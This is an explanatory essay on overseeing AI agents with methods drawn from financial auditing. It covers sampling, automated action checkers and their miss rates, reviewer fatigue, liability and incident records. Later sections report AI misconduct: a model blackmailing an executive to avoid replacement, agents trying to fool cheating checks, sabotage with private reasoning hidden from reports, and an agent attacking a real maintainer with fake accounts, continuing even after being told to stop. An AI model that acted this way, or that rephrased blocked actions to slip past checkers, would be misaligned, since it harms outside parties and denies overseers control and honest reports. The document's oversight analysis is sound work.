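Auditors already give large items more attention. The PCAOB tells them to examine an item individually if they cannot justify the risk that sampling would miss it, for example if an error in that item could exceed the total error they can tolerate. They can also select items with probability proportional to size. If an auditor selects 100 payments this way from a total of $10 million, a $50,000 payment has about a 50 per cent chance of selection and a $500 payment has a 0.5 per cent chance.

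The weight given to an agent's action should reflect the damage it could do, which may not be financial. Suppose 100 of the firm's 500,000 daily actions change a supplier's bank account, delete records or alter permissions. A manager who spends 40 of her 50 reviews on this group covers 40 per cent of it, instead of the 0.01 per cent she would cover on average by choosing all 50 at random. She should draw the other ten at random from the remaining actions, because otherwise an agent that found a harmful action outside this group could take it with no chance of review.

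A firm can also rank work by how likely it is to be wrong. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested this on false successes, in which an agent reports that it has finished a task but has not. A small statistical classifier flagged the most suspicious 10 per cent of runs, which included 72 per cent of the false successes. The best ranking by a language model caught 13 per cent, little better than the 10 per cent expected from a random selection. The classifier took about a millisecond per run, while the language model took four seconds. Half of the flagged runs were false alarms, which is acceptable if a person checks each one but not if the system cancels them automatically.

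*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) treats choosing which decisions to review as a mathematical problem. An AI system gives a confidence score with each decision, and the auditor tries to review as few decisions as possible while keeping the share of errors she misses below a chosen limit. She learns whether a decision was wrong only by reviewing it, so if she skipped every high-confidence decision, she couldn't tell whether the scores were reliable. The limit applies to the long-run average and counts every error equally, so a firm could meet it and still miss its most expensive mistake.

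### Checking every action

Automated review can remove the need to sample. The IAASB now lists automated tools that test every item in a population as an option for auditors. These tools eliminate sampling risk, the risk that testing a sample leads to a different conclusion than testing the whole population would. They do not eliminate what the PCAOB calls nonsampling risk, because an auditor can examine every transaction and still use the wrong test or fail to recognise a false document.

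Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such system in commercial use. Claude Code is a coding agent that used to ask its user before running most commands. In auto mode, a fast filter checks each proposed action, and a slower check reviews whatever the filter flags. The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action.

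Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave the same system 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not.

*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) compared checking every action with checking only those that a set of rules flagged as risky. It used recordings of agents doing workplace tasks, just over half of which ended in harm.

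Wu and colleagues built a checker for cases where the same command can be harmful or harmless. It runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace, records what changes, and decides whether to keep the result or restore the old state. They tested it on tasks with harm hidden inside a tool, each paired with a harmless task that used an identical command.

| Check | Unit | Harmful ones missed | Harmless ones stopped |
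|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, real use at Anthropic | Actions | 17% | 0.4% |
| Auto mode, ambiguous tasks (Ji and colleagues) | Actions that reached the check | 70% | 32% |
| Every action (Zhang and colleagues) | Runs | 19% | 12% |
| Actions selected by rules (Zhang and colleagues) | Runs | 27% | 6% |
| Observed effects (Wu and colleagues) | Tasks | 16% | 1% |

The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Anthropic's 17 per cent is based on only 52 harmful actions, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to the action.

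Auto mode also left some actions unchecked, which is the same problem auditors have with omitted items. Anthropic let agents edit files inside a project without a check, partly because users can review and reverse such edits. Ji and colleagues found that 37 per cent of the actions that changed something fell outside the check for this reason, and that agents often edited a file when the command they expected was unavailable. When these unchecked actions are counted, the system missed 81 per cent of the harmful actions.

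Anthropic has since strengthened the system, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that misses on one set of artificial attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. In another test, the system blocked 89 per cent of dangerous commands, while people asked to approve the same commands stopped 13.6 per cent. These are Anthropic's figures for its own product, but the gap in the second test is too large for modest bias to explain. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

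At a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, the firm's 500,000 harmless actions a day would produce 2,000 mistaken blocks, 40 times as many as the manager could review. Auto mode avoids most of this review by returning a blocked action to the agent, which usually finds another way to do the task. It involves the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. But this also lets an agent attempting a harmful action rephrase it and try again. If each version had an independent 17 per cent chance of getting through, at least one of three would get through 43 per cent of the time.

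Checking fewer actions can be the better choice when harm is rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 runs are harmful. At the rates Zhang and colleagues measured, checking every action would catch about 82 of them and flag about 11,800 harmless runs. Checking only selected actions would catch 73 and flag 5,900, using less than a third as much computation. But the rules for selecting actions need careful tuning, as the first set Zhang and colleagues tried caught only 37 per cent of harmful runs.

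The choice of checker matters just as much. *AgentForesight* (2026) tested how well models could spot failures while a team of agents was still working. A small model trained for the job raised false alarms on 2 per cent of the runs in which nothing went wrong. GPT-4.1, a much larger general model, did so on 86 per cent, and another general model on 98 per cent.

Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. Wu and colleagues built a checker that took about three seconds per decision and cost 1.9 cents per task, or $9,500 for 500,000 tasks. Almost all of that was for the model's judgement. Without the trial run, the checker still cost 1.7 cents per task, but it was far less selective and blocked 62 per cent of the harmless tasks.

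Restoring a workspace does not undo a sent email or a bank transfer, so the sealed copy used for a trial run must have no connection to the outside world. A malicious tool might still detect the trial and behave well until it ends. Wu and colleagues did not test this possibility.

People still need to review a sample when automated checks are in place, because someone has to find out what the checker misses. The building firm could have a model check every payment and have the manager use her 50 daily reviews on payments the model approved. If she uses 40 on the most dangerous kinds and picks ten at random, she will need 30 working days to complete the 300 random reviews that give a 95 per cent chance of finding a flaw present in 1 per cent of approved payments. If she picks all 50 at random, she will need only six days but will see almost none of the most dangerous kinds.

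## The attention of human reviewers

The building firm's manager can review 50 payments a day, but her fiftieth review is probably worse than her first. She gets tired, and her job has changed.

Human approval worked partly because people produced work about as fast as other people could read it. Suppose a clerk needs 20 minutes to match an invoice with its order, query the price and type in the payment. He finishes 18 in a six-hour day, and a colleague who needs six minutes to check each one can keep up with three such clerks, without any policy having to set that ratio.

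| Items to review in six hours | Time for each | Reviewers needed to give each six minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 minutes | 1 |
| 600 | 36 seconds | 10 |
| 6,000 | 3.6 seconds | 100 |

The manager can read the supplier's name and the amount in 3.6 seconds. But she would fall behind well before the volume reached 6,000 items. If 70 arrive each day and she checks 60 properly, the backlog grows by ten a day and reaches five days' work after six weeks, by which time somebody will probably have asked her to go faster.

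### Watching for something rare

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on long patrols failed to notice submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem with a dial whose pointer moved one step a second and occasionally jumped two. Volunteers had to press a key at each double jump, which happened 12 times every half-hour. *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) reports that they missed about 16 per cent of the jumps in the first half-hour of a two-hour watch and more than a quarter in each later half-hour. Volunteers who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest did not get worse.

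*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes the older vigilance studies, which used fleeting signals, from the work of a radiologist, who can look at an X-ray for as long as she likes. An invoice also stays on the screen, so it is easier to catch than a fleeting signal such as a jumping pointer.

But people miss rare things even when they control the pace. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search imitation X-ray images of luggage. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that the volunteers missed 7 per cent of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 image in 100 did. The usual explanation, according to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, is that people who seldom find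 anything give up each search sooner. Training does not remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport security staff.

Reviewers therefore tend to be less thorough when an agent is more reliable. The firm is still better off with the reliable agent, because at the volunteers' miss rates a reviewer would overlook 350 errors in 10,000 items if half were wrong, but only 30 if one in a hundred were. However, a firm that measured its reviewers when errors were common would overestimate the share they catch when errors are rare.

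### Relying on the machine's advice

Reviewers of an agent's work also see what the agent recommends. Psychologists call the tendency to go along with such advice automation bias, and it produces two kinds of mistake. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated both in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), using students in a simple flight simulator. Students with a computer aid that was usually right responded to about 59 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while students without an aid responded to 97 per cent. When the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, about two-thirds of its users followed the recommendation.

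Expertise makes reviewers less likely to be misled by a machine's wrong suggestions, but does not prevent it. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced group was right 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46 per cent when it was wrong. The least experienced group dropped from 80 per cent to 20 per cent.

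Accountability seems to reduce reviewers' bias toward trusting the machine. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite an experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on the machine. A firm should therefore name the person accountable for an approval, provided it also gives that person time to check.

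### How people approve agents' requests

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40 per cent of those seven, or 32 per cent excluding a phone call to the airport that nearly everyone considered harmless. They spent 142 seconds on all 18 requests, or about eight seconds each. People might take more care with their own money and messages.

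Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic. This is weak evidence of carelessness, because most of the requests are safe. A more informative test showed each of 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command during a coding session. The testers stopped only 13.6 per cent of these commands. They stopped about 17 per cent of those that appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

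The decline looks like the one Mackworth found, although testers who reached 50 requests may have been hastier from the start. The testers were also working on someone else's code. Developers protecting their own would probably do better than 13.6 per cent, but they would have to do several times better before approval was a dependable control.

Developers' own accounts are consistent with this. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 64 per cent said they often approved at least one kind of action without a close look. The figure was almost as high, at 61 per cent, among those who carefully read the code that agents wrote. It was 70 per cent among developers who knew of security incidents or bad practices involving agents, compared with 43 per cent among those who did not. This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how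 much and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many incidents they heard of and how many requests they approved.

Some people stop reviewing requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and human review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, typically to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request was uninformative, for example because it named a script but not what the script would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which is based on interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 115, warns toolmakers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may come from fatigue. A program that learned from a tired user's approvals would learn to stop asking for them.

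### How people review AI-written code

A pull request is a proposed change to code on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A reviewer can approve it, ask for changes or comment on particular lines. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents in 2025. Their approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the second half. Comments on particular lines fell by 22 per cent between their earliest and latest reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over those months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

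Agents may have written better code by the end, which would justify more approvals and fewer comments. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality, so they could not rule this out. They also found that the median wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, and they attribute the increase to longer queues, not slower reading.

Bodkin and colleagues looked at a longer period and many more projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the share of pull requests with at least one human review stayed near 80 per cent for those with no sign of AI use, and was typically somewhat lower for the rest. But comments per thousand lines fell to 46 per cent of their former rate for code without signs of AI and to 36 per cent for code with them. Over the same period, regular contributors who used AI roughly tripled their output. If output tripled while the comment rate fell to 36 per cent, reviewers would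 have written about as many comments as before, spread over three times as much code. This calculation is rough because the output figure is a median across contributors and the comment rate is an average over all the code. Still, the result is what one would expect if reviewers had a fixed amount of attention.

Other studies found more scrutiny of agents' work. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that people exchanged 11.8 per cent more rounds of discussion over AI-written code than over human-written code. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) found that reviewers were slower, asked more questions and accepted fewer changes when agents' changes affected security. These results are compatible with findings of less scrutiny if reviewers save their attention for changes that look dangerous. That is sensible, but harmful changes that look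 routine would then get the least attention.

### Oversight saturation

Reid and colleagues attribute oversight saturation to agents acting too fast and on too large a scale for their human overseers to keep up. Adding agents makes it worse. Reviewers begin to trust the output too much, repeated requests wear down their judgement until they approve by reflex, and over time they may lose the skills they need to spot mistakes. Reid and colleagues warn that this can happen long before a failure gets through. A reviewer who approves 50 sound payments without reading them leaves the same record as one who reads them all.

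Their first proposed control is a maximum load for each reviewer, based on the risk of the items. The firm also tracks how old the queue is, how long reviewers spend on each item and how often they overrule the agent. When the load exceeds the limit, the system slows the agents down, pauses the less important ones or brings in more reviewers. This turns the old match between the speed of writing and the speed of reading into an explicit rule, but the firm loses some of the speed it adopted the agents for.

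They also want automated rules to handle low-risk, reversible actions so that people review only the rest, and search and summary tools to help reviewers follow what the agents did. Reviewers need the authority to stop an agent or reverse its work, because otherwise they can only approve it. A firm should also reserve some decisions for people so that they maintain their skills.

### What European law asks of overseers

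Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system with a button or similar control. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. For systems that identify people at a distance, such as by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

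None of this applies yet, because an amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Once they apply, the duties would cover an agent that screened the building firm's job applicants, but probably not one that only pays invoices.

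*Regulating AI Agents* criticises the article for assuming that people can follow a system's behaviour as it happens and that halting or reversing it is feasible. It also points out that the company supplying a system must specify oversight measures, but the company using it has no clear duty to put them into practice. The company using the system does have to assign competent people with training and authority.

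The article sets no maximum workload or minimum time per decision. A firm could give a trained overseer a stop button and 6,000 decisions a day to review, and a court would have to decide whether that counts as effective oversight. The requirement to be aware of automation bias is also a weak protection if developers who know about the risks of agents are no more careful than other developers.

### Fewer and better-placed approvals

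Asking people less often is the obvious remedy for fatigue. Yan's experiment compared three ways of handling the same 18 actions.

| Who decided | Requests per person | Actions beyond the task that were stopped | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person, every time | 18 | 60% | 142 seconds |
| A model, which passed doubtful actions to the person | 10 | 54% | 120 seconds |
| The person's standing rules, with the option "ask me" | 10.9 | 40% | 129 seconds |

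Fewer requests did not make people stricter. People who wrote their own rules set 81 per cent of those rules to "ask me", then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions referred to them. However, ten or eighteen requests are too few to tire anyone, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people would handle hundreds in a working day.

The stage at which an agent asks for approval may matter more. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it shows them before starting, but only 3 per cent of requests for a single action. Users must have rejected many of those plans because they wanted something else, not because the plans were dangerous. But the rejections suggest that people read plans, and a user can judge whether a plan matches what she wants better than any automatic check can. Approving a plan protects her only if the system then holds the agent to it.

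Approval requests should also describe what the action will do. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who saw a line-by-line list of changes were less likely to approve destructive commands. The manager needs to read "this supplier's bank account changed yesterday", not just "approve payment 48213?".

An automatic check can give reviewers more time for each item and make errors less rare among the items they review. Suppose 6 of 6,000 payments are bad, and a check sends the manager the 60 most suspicious, including 5 of the 6 bad ones. She now has six minutes for each, and 1 in 12 is bad instead of 1 in 1,000. The sixth bad payment gets through unless she happens to find it in a random sample of the others.

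Having people repeat the automatic check on every item would add little. In Anthropic's test, the testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the check missed.

### Limits on agents per supervisor

Robotics researchers have a simple estimate of how many machines one person can run, which they call fan-out. If a machine works alone for N minutes and then needs I minutes of attention, the number is

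N / I + 1

A supervisor can run six agents if each works for 30 minutes between six-minute reviews. If a new model does the same work in three minutes, she can run only one, and it will spend two-thirds of its time waiting for her to finish a review. These agent counts are upper limits, because they assume that no two agents need her at once and that she loses no time switching between them.

Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain tested such limits with operators who redirected simulated missiles in flight. In their results, published in 2007, operators coped with up to 12 missiles but performed worse with 16. Those numbers do not carry over to payments, so the firm would have to measure its own reviewers' limits.

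The firm could also easily meet a cap on agents without reducing its reviewers' workload, because one agent can make 6,000 payments and some agents can start others. It would do better to cap the number of decisions that reach each reviewer in an hour, however many agents they come from.

### Planted errors

A firm can test whether reviewers are still paying attention by adding known errors to the material they review. Airports do this by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. To estimate how much reviewers miss because of overload, Reid and colleagues recommend comparing what they catch under their normal load with what they catch when they have plenty of time.

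A precise estimate takes many planted errors. If the manager catches 14 of 20, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 88 per cent. If she catches 140 of 200, the range narrows to about 63 to 76 per cent. The payment system must also be unable to pay a planted invoice. Anthropic took a similar precaution by changing only the text that its testers saw.

Planting errors is a better way to measure reviewers' attention than to improve it. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Neither making people slow down nor having two people search together helped. Short bursts in which targets were common, with feedback on each answer, increased both detection and false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test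 cases did no better than having two people read each image.

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether people understand the work they have approved. In their plan for AI companies, independent auditors choose a piece of research and question the people responsible, who may not use AI to answer. If nobody can explain how it works, the company has to pause that work and anything that depends on it. The proposal is untested, and people could rehearse their answers. But it would expose a team that had stopped reading what it approved, and the building firm could easily do something similar by asking the manager each month why she approved five specific payments.

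### Proof in place of reading

For some software, a machine-checked proof can replace much of the reading. Someone first states a property in precise mathematical language, such as "this program never writes outside its own memory". A person or a model then writes a proof that the program always has that property, and a small program called a proof checker verifies every step. The checker applies the same rules to every step, however long the proof is and whoever wrote it. A copy of the model that wrote the program can therefore write the proof too, and a blind spot shared by the two copies is not a problem as long as the stated property is right.

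Until recently, formal verification took too much skilled labour for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic described a project with its partner Theorem in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. Anthropic's model Claude wrote machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs it had found.

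People must still judge whether the property is the right one. One of the proofs, for a library for a type of chip called RISC-V, shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It does not cover larger inputs, programs that do several things at once, or whether the library gives correct answers.

A narrow property like this is short enough to read carefully but guarantees little, while a full description of what a program should do guarantees much more and takes longer to judge. For seL4, nobody had to check the proof's roughly 200,000 lines by eye, but the description of correct behaviour was about 4,900 lines long.

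The building firm might obtain a proof that its payment program never pays an invoice without an approval. The proof would be valid even if the program accepted an approval from the agent that entered the invoice. An agent that wrote both the property to be proved and the proof could also define "approval" so loosely that everything qualified. Someone should therefore read the property and its definitions closely, which nobody can do for 6,000 payments, and reread them whenever they change. Once the firm has a sound proof that the program enforces the daily cap, the manager can stop checking payments against the cap and use the time to check whether the steel arrived.

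## Punishment, compulsory leave and personal warning signs

Besides proofs, caps and reviews, which apply to the work, firms have controls that apply to the worker. They can dismiss workers, require them to take leave, and watch for warning signs such as a car they couldn't afford on their salary. An AI agent has no career, body or private life, so a firm that replaces its clerks with agents has to work out what purpose these controls served.

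### Deterrence

The economist Gary Becker was once late for a student's oral exam and had to choose between a car park and an illegal space on the street. He weighed the price of a ticket and the chance of getting one against the cost of the car park, and parked illegally. In *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968), he applied the same reasoning to crime in general. In its simplest form, a penalty deters when

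p × F > G

where p is the chance that the offender gets caught and punished, F the penalty and G the gain. If the building firm's clerk could steal $100,000 and would lose $500,000 in wages, pension and legal penalties, p has to be above 20 per cent. If she would also have to give the money back, 17 per cent is enough, but that is often not how it goes. In the ACFE survey of 2026, 56 per cent of the victims recovered nothing.

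Punishment is less certain than most employees probably imagine. According to ACFE, 68 per cent of the fraudsters were dismissed, and employers referred 54 per cent of the cases to law enforcement, down from 69 per cent in the 2008 edition. Of those referrals, 72 per cent ended in a conviction or a guilty plea, which is about 39 per cent of the known frauds. Owners and executives, whose frauds cost the most, received no internal punishment in 12 per cent of cases, compared with 2 per cent for ordinary employees.

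It is hard to say what F is for an agent. A firm can shut the agent down or take away its permissions, which stops the conduct whether or not the agent minds. Criminologists call this incapacitation, and it works better on agents than on people, because the firm can lock out every copy at once and a dismissed copy does not go to work for another firm. Deterrence, by contrast, works in advance, and only on an actor that expects the penalty and wants to avoid it.

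A model's outputs can still depend on what it has read about consequences, so a threat might change its behaviour, but not necessarily for the better. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic's researchers gave models a fictional office job and let them find out that an executive planned to replace them. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs. The researchers had designed the story to leave few alternatives, so the figure does not predict behaviour in a real office. In the less artificial Hugging Face incident, most of the attacking agents expected a check for cheating and tried to fool it. People who fear detection also do this, but many of them decide not to steal.

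Developers do use something like reward and punishment when they train a model. This happens before the firm uses the model, and it changes what the model tends to do instead of giving it something to lose. The developer, which the firm may never have spoken to, therefore controls the incentives that matter most for an agent's conduct.

### Liability for the operator and the developer

The law can't jail an AI agent, but it can make someone else pay for the agent's mistakes. In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline argued before a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected that argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay him about C$800.

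Liability puts F back into the inequality, but for a different decision. The clerk weighs the penalty when she could steal, while the owner of the building firm weighs it months earlier, when he decides how much to spend on controls. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in any year that his agents lose $1 million of clients' deposits, and a check costing $20,000 a year would cut this to 1 per cent.

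| What the owner expects to pay if the money is lost | Yearly saving from the check | Is it worth $20,000 to him? |
|---|---|---|
| The full $1 million | $40,000 | Yes |
| The full amount, but clients can prove their case only one time in three | $13,300 | No |
| At most $300,000, because that is all the firm has | $12,000 | No |
| A premium set by an insurer who covers the full loss and inspects the controls | $40,000 | Yes |

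The check prevents $40,000 of expected harm in every row. In a 1986 article, Steven Shavell called the situation in the third row the judgment-proof problem. It seems likely to matter for agents, because a very small company can now run enough of them to do a lot of damage. Compulsory insurance is one remedy, but insurers need loss records to set a sensible premium, and there are few for agents. The second row depends on evidence, which is a reason to require firms to keep records of what their agents did.

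Making only the operator liable would leave out the developer, which trains the model. The operator can limit what its agents may do, but it can't repair a disposition that every copy shares. The developer can, and one repair helps every customer. Making only the developer liable would hold it responsible for permissions it doesn't know about, such as when an operator lets one agent both enter and approve payments. It makes sense for each to answer for what it controls, although courts will have trouble dividing responsibility when a bad disposition and a careless permission both contribute to the harm.

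It is uncertain how much more careful liability would make people, because a penalty does not make them guard against a failure they have not thought of. Knight Capital had a strong financial motive to be careful, since a runaway program would lose its own money, but it still did not connect its $2 million limit to anything that could block an order.

### Two weeks away from the desk

Many frauds need daily upkeep. Suppose a clerk at the building firm pockets a client's $10,000 instalment. A week later she records a second client's payment as if it came from the first, and then a third client's as if it came from the second. The books look right as long as she keeps doing this. If she is away for two weeks, the firm sends a reminder to someone who has already paid, and he calls to complain.

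In a 1996 letter, the US Federal Reserve advised that bank employees in sensitive positions should be away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks a year, since most embezzlement requires the wrongdoer's continual presence. The absence has to last long enough for pending transactions to clear, and someone else has to do the work meanwhile. The letter also said that banks should cut off the absent employee's remote access and stop colleagues from carrying out her instructions.

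Jérôme Kerviel, the trader whose hidden positions cost the French bank Société Générale €4.9 billion in 2008, took only four days off in 2007. He told investigators that a trader who takes no holiday does not want anyone else to look at his book.

ACFE found that 27 per cent of the victim organisations had job rotation or mandatory vacation. Their median loss was $65,000, 49 per cent lower than the $128,000 for those without. The typical fraud lasted 8 months with the control and 12 without.

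This is consistent with the control working, but doesn't prove it. The control was present in 8 per cent of organisations with fewer than 100 employees and 32 per cent of larger ones, so organisations with and without it tend to differ in size. Size alone probably explains little, because the median loss varied only between $100,000 and $126,000 across the four size groups. A more serious problem is that an organisation with this unusual control probably has most of the common ones too. Each of the 18 controls in the survey was associated with lower losses, by 37 per cent on average. A code of conduct was associated with a 50 per cent reduction, and hardly anyone believes that the code itself has so large an effect.

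The median can also fall without anyone saving money. Suppose a firm discovers thefts of $50,000, $100,000 and $150,000, with a median of $100,000. It then introduces compulsory leave, which reveals two thefts of $10,000 that nobody would otherwise have noticed. The median drops to $50,000, though the three large thefts cost as much as before. The argument from upkeep supports the rule better than the survey does.

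Agents weaken the compulsory leave rule because they keep working while the person who instructed them is away. If the accounts manager has told an agent to move clients' payments around, it will continue during her leave without her needing remote access. The Federal Reserve's advice about instructions from absent staff covers this if the firm reads it to include software. During her two weeks away, someone else should rewrite the agents' instructions from the firm's own procedures, without copying hers.

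The firm can put its agents on leave as well. The stand-in should be a different model or a person, because a copy that reads the first agent's notes may carry on with whatever that agent was doing. The firm also has to cancel any tasks that the absent agent has scheduled or handed to other agents. Two weeks is still about right, even though an agent does a fortnight's work in an hour, because the length of the leave depends on how long clients take to open their post and complain. This costs much less than sending a clerk away, because the stand-in can start at once.

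Neither kind of leave helps against a fraud that needs no upkeep. For example, an agent might follow instructions hidden in an invoice and send the whole sum in one transfer.

### Living beyond one's means

ACFE also asked examiners whether the fraudster had shown any of 20 behavioural warning signs. The fraudster had shown at least one in 84 per cent of cases, and 39 per cent of fraudsters were living beyond their means.

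| Warning sign | Share of fraudsters | Counterpart in an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Living beyond means | 39% | None |
| Financial difficulties | 29% | None |
| Unusually close to a vendor or customer | 17% | Payments or messages that favour one supplier |
| Unwilling to share duties | 12% | Resisting a handover, or working outside the shared records |
| Irritable, suspicious or defensive | 11% | None that means much, since training shapes a model's tone |
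| Bullying or intimidation | 11% | Pressing people or other agents to approve something |
| Divorce or family problems | 9% | None |

The two most common warning signs concern the fraudster's own money, and an agent has none. In 45 per cent of cases the fraudster had trouble at work before or during the fraud, such as a poor evaluation, a refused raise or the fear of losing the job. An agent doesn't have these troubles either. Refusing to take holidays was a rarer sign, but those frauds had a median loss of $250,000. Every agent works without holidays, so this sign can't help identify a dishonest one.

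The firm may lose less here than the survey suggests. The survey covers only known fraudsters, and examiners described them afterwards, when a new car looks more suspicious than it did at the time. Honest people also get divorced and run up debts. Suppose 10 of 1,000 employees steal and 84 per cent of them show a sign, while 30 per cent of the honest ones do too. A manager who investigated everyone with a sign would look at about 305 people to find 8 thieves. The 30 per cent is a guess, but it would have to be far lower for the signs to justify more than a closer look.

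The counterparts that do exist all appear in the agent's work, where a computer can look for them. A firm can count how often an agent pays one supplier faster than the others, or tries to open a file that its task does not need. Few employers would collect the same kind of evidence about a clerk's marriage.

Personal warning signs remain useful for monitoring the people who control the agents. A manager who writes the agents' instructions needs fewer colleagues to commit fraud, so a sign such as her buying a boat matters more than it used to.

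### Pausing, handing over and keeping records

A firm can also oversee agents in ways that no employee would put up with. It can pause an agent in the middle of a task without notice, record every step it takes, and give the same month's invoices to another model to compare the results. It can also rerun a past situation with one fact changed, and test a copy thousands of times before the agent makes its first real payment.

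For people, the closest equivalent to the last of these is a background check. Among the ACFE victims, 64 per cent had run one on the person who later defrauded them, and 88 per cent of those checks found nothing wrong. This is unsurprising, because 88 per cent of the fraudsters had never been charged with or convicted of fraud.

These powers would also let a firm test whether compulsory leave works, using an experiment that no employer could run on its staff. In a test system, the firm could plant harmless schemes that need daily upkeep, pause a random half of the agents, and count how many schemes are discovered in each group.

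Full records help only if someone reads them. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 records of past runs, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had got into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of records, which staff came across in August while collecting material for an outside evaluator. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, so Anthropic had held the evidence for about seven months without knowing it, despite having good reason to look carefully. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and had its model Claude review the 9.2 million that looked as if they might involve internet access. This turned up nothing else as serious.

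The contents of the record also matter. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, compared models' private reasoning with what they presented to the user. In test cases where Mythos Preview was continuing sabotage it had already reasoned about, AISI found a mismatch 65 per cent of the time, against 5 to 8 per cent for two earlier Anthropic models. A firm that kept only Mythos Preview's reports would have missed its private reasoning in most of those cases.

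### Replaying the July incident

AISI's researchers used the institute's own incident in July 2026 to try replaying and repeated testing on a larger scale than almost any firm could manage. The institute had set several models a hacking exercise with live internet access and some safety filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 122 runs, and in 10 of them an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs by Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and set up fake accounts to press him to accept it. AISI (2026) reported that no harm resulted.

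Pausing the agents worked well here. Security staff noticed unusual data leaving their systems on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. But they could pause the agents only after noticing a problem, and they noticed it from network traffic rather than from anything the agents had reported.

During the attack, Mythos 5 had described the software's maintainer as a simulated character, which suggested the innocent explanation that it had misunderstood and would have stopped if it had known he was real. An investigator could only ask a human suspect whether this was true, but Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) could test it on the model in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Agents on long tasks regularly condense their earlier work into a summary and continue from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted its code, added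 facts to it, and let the model continue. Another program made up the internet's replies so that nobody could get hurt.

They made up to 16 additions, all indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, or that the internet was real. Mythos 5 kept attacking in every run. When they asked the model directly instead of letting it work, about four additions were enough for it to answer more than half the time that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. After they added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

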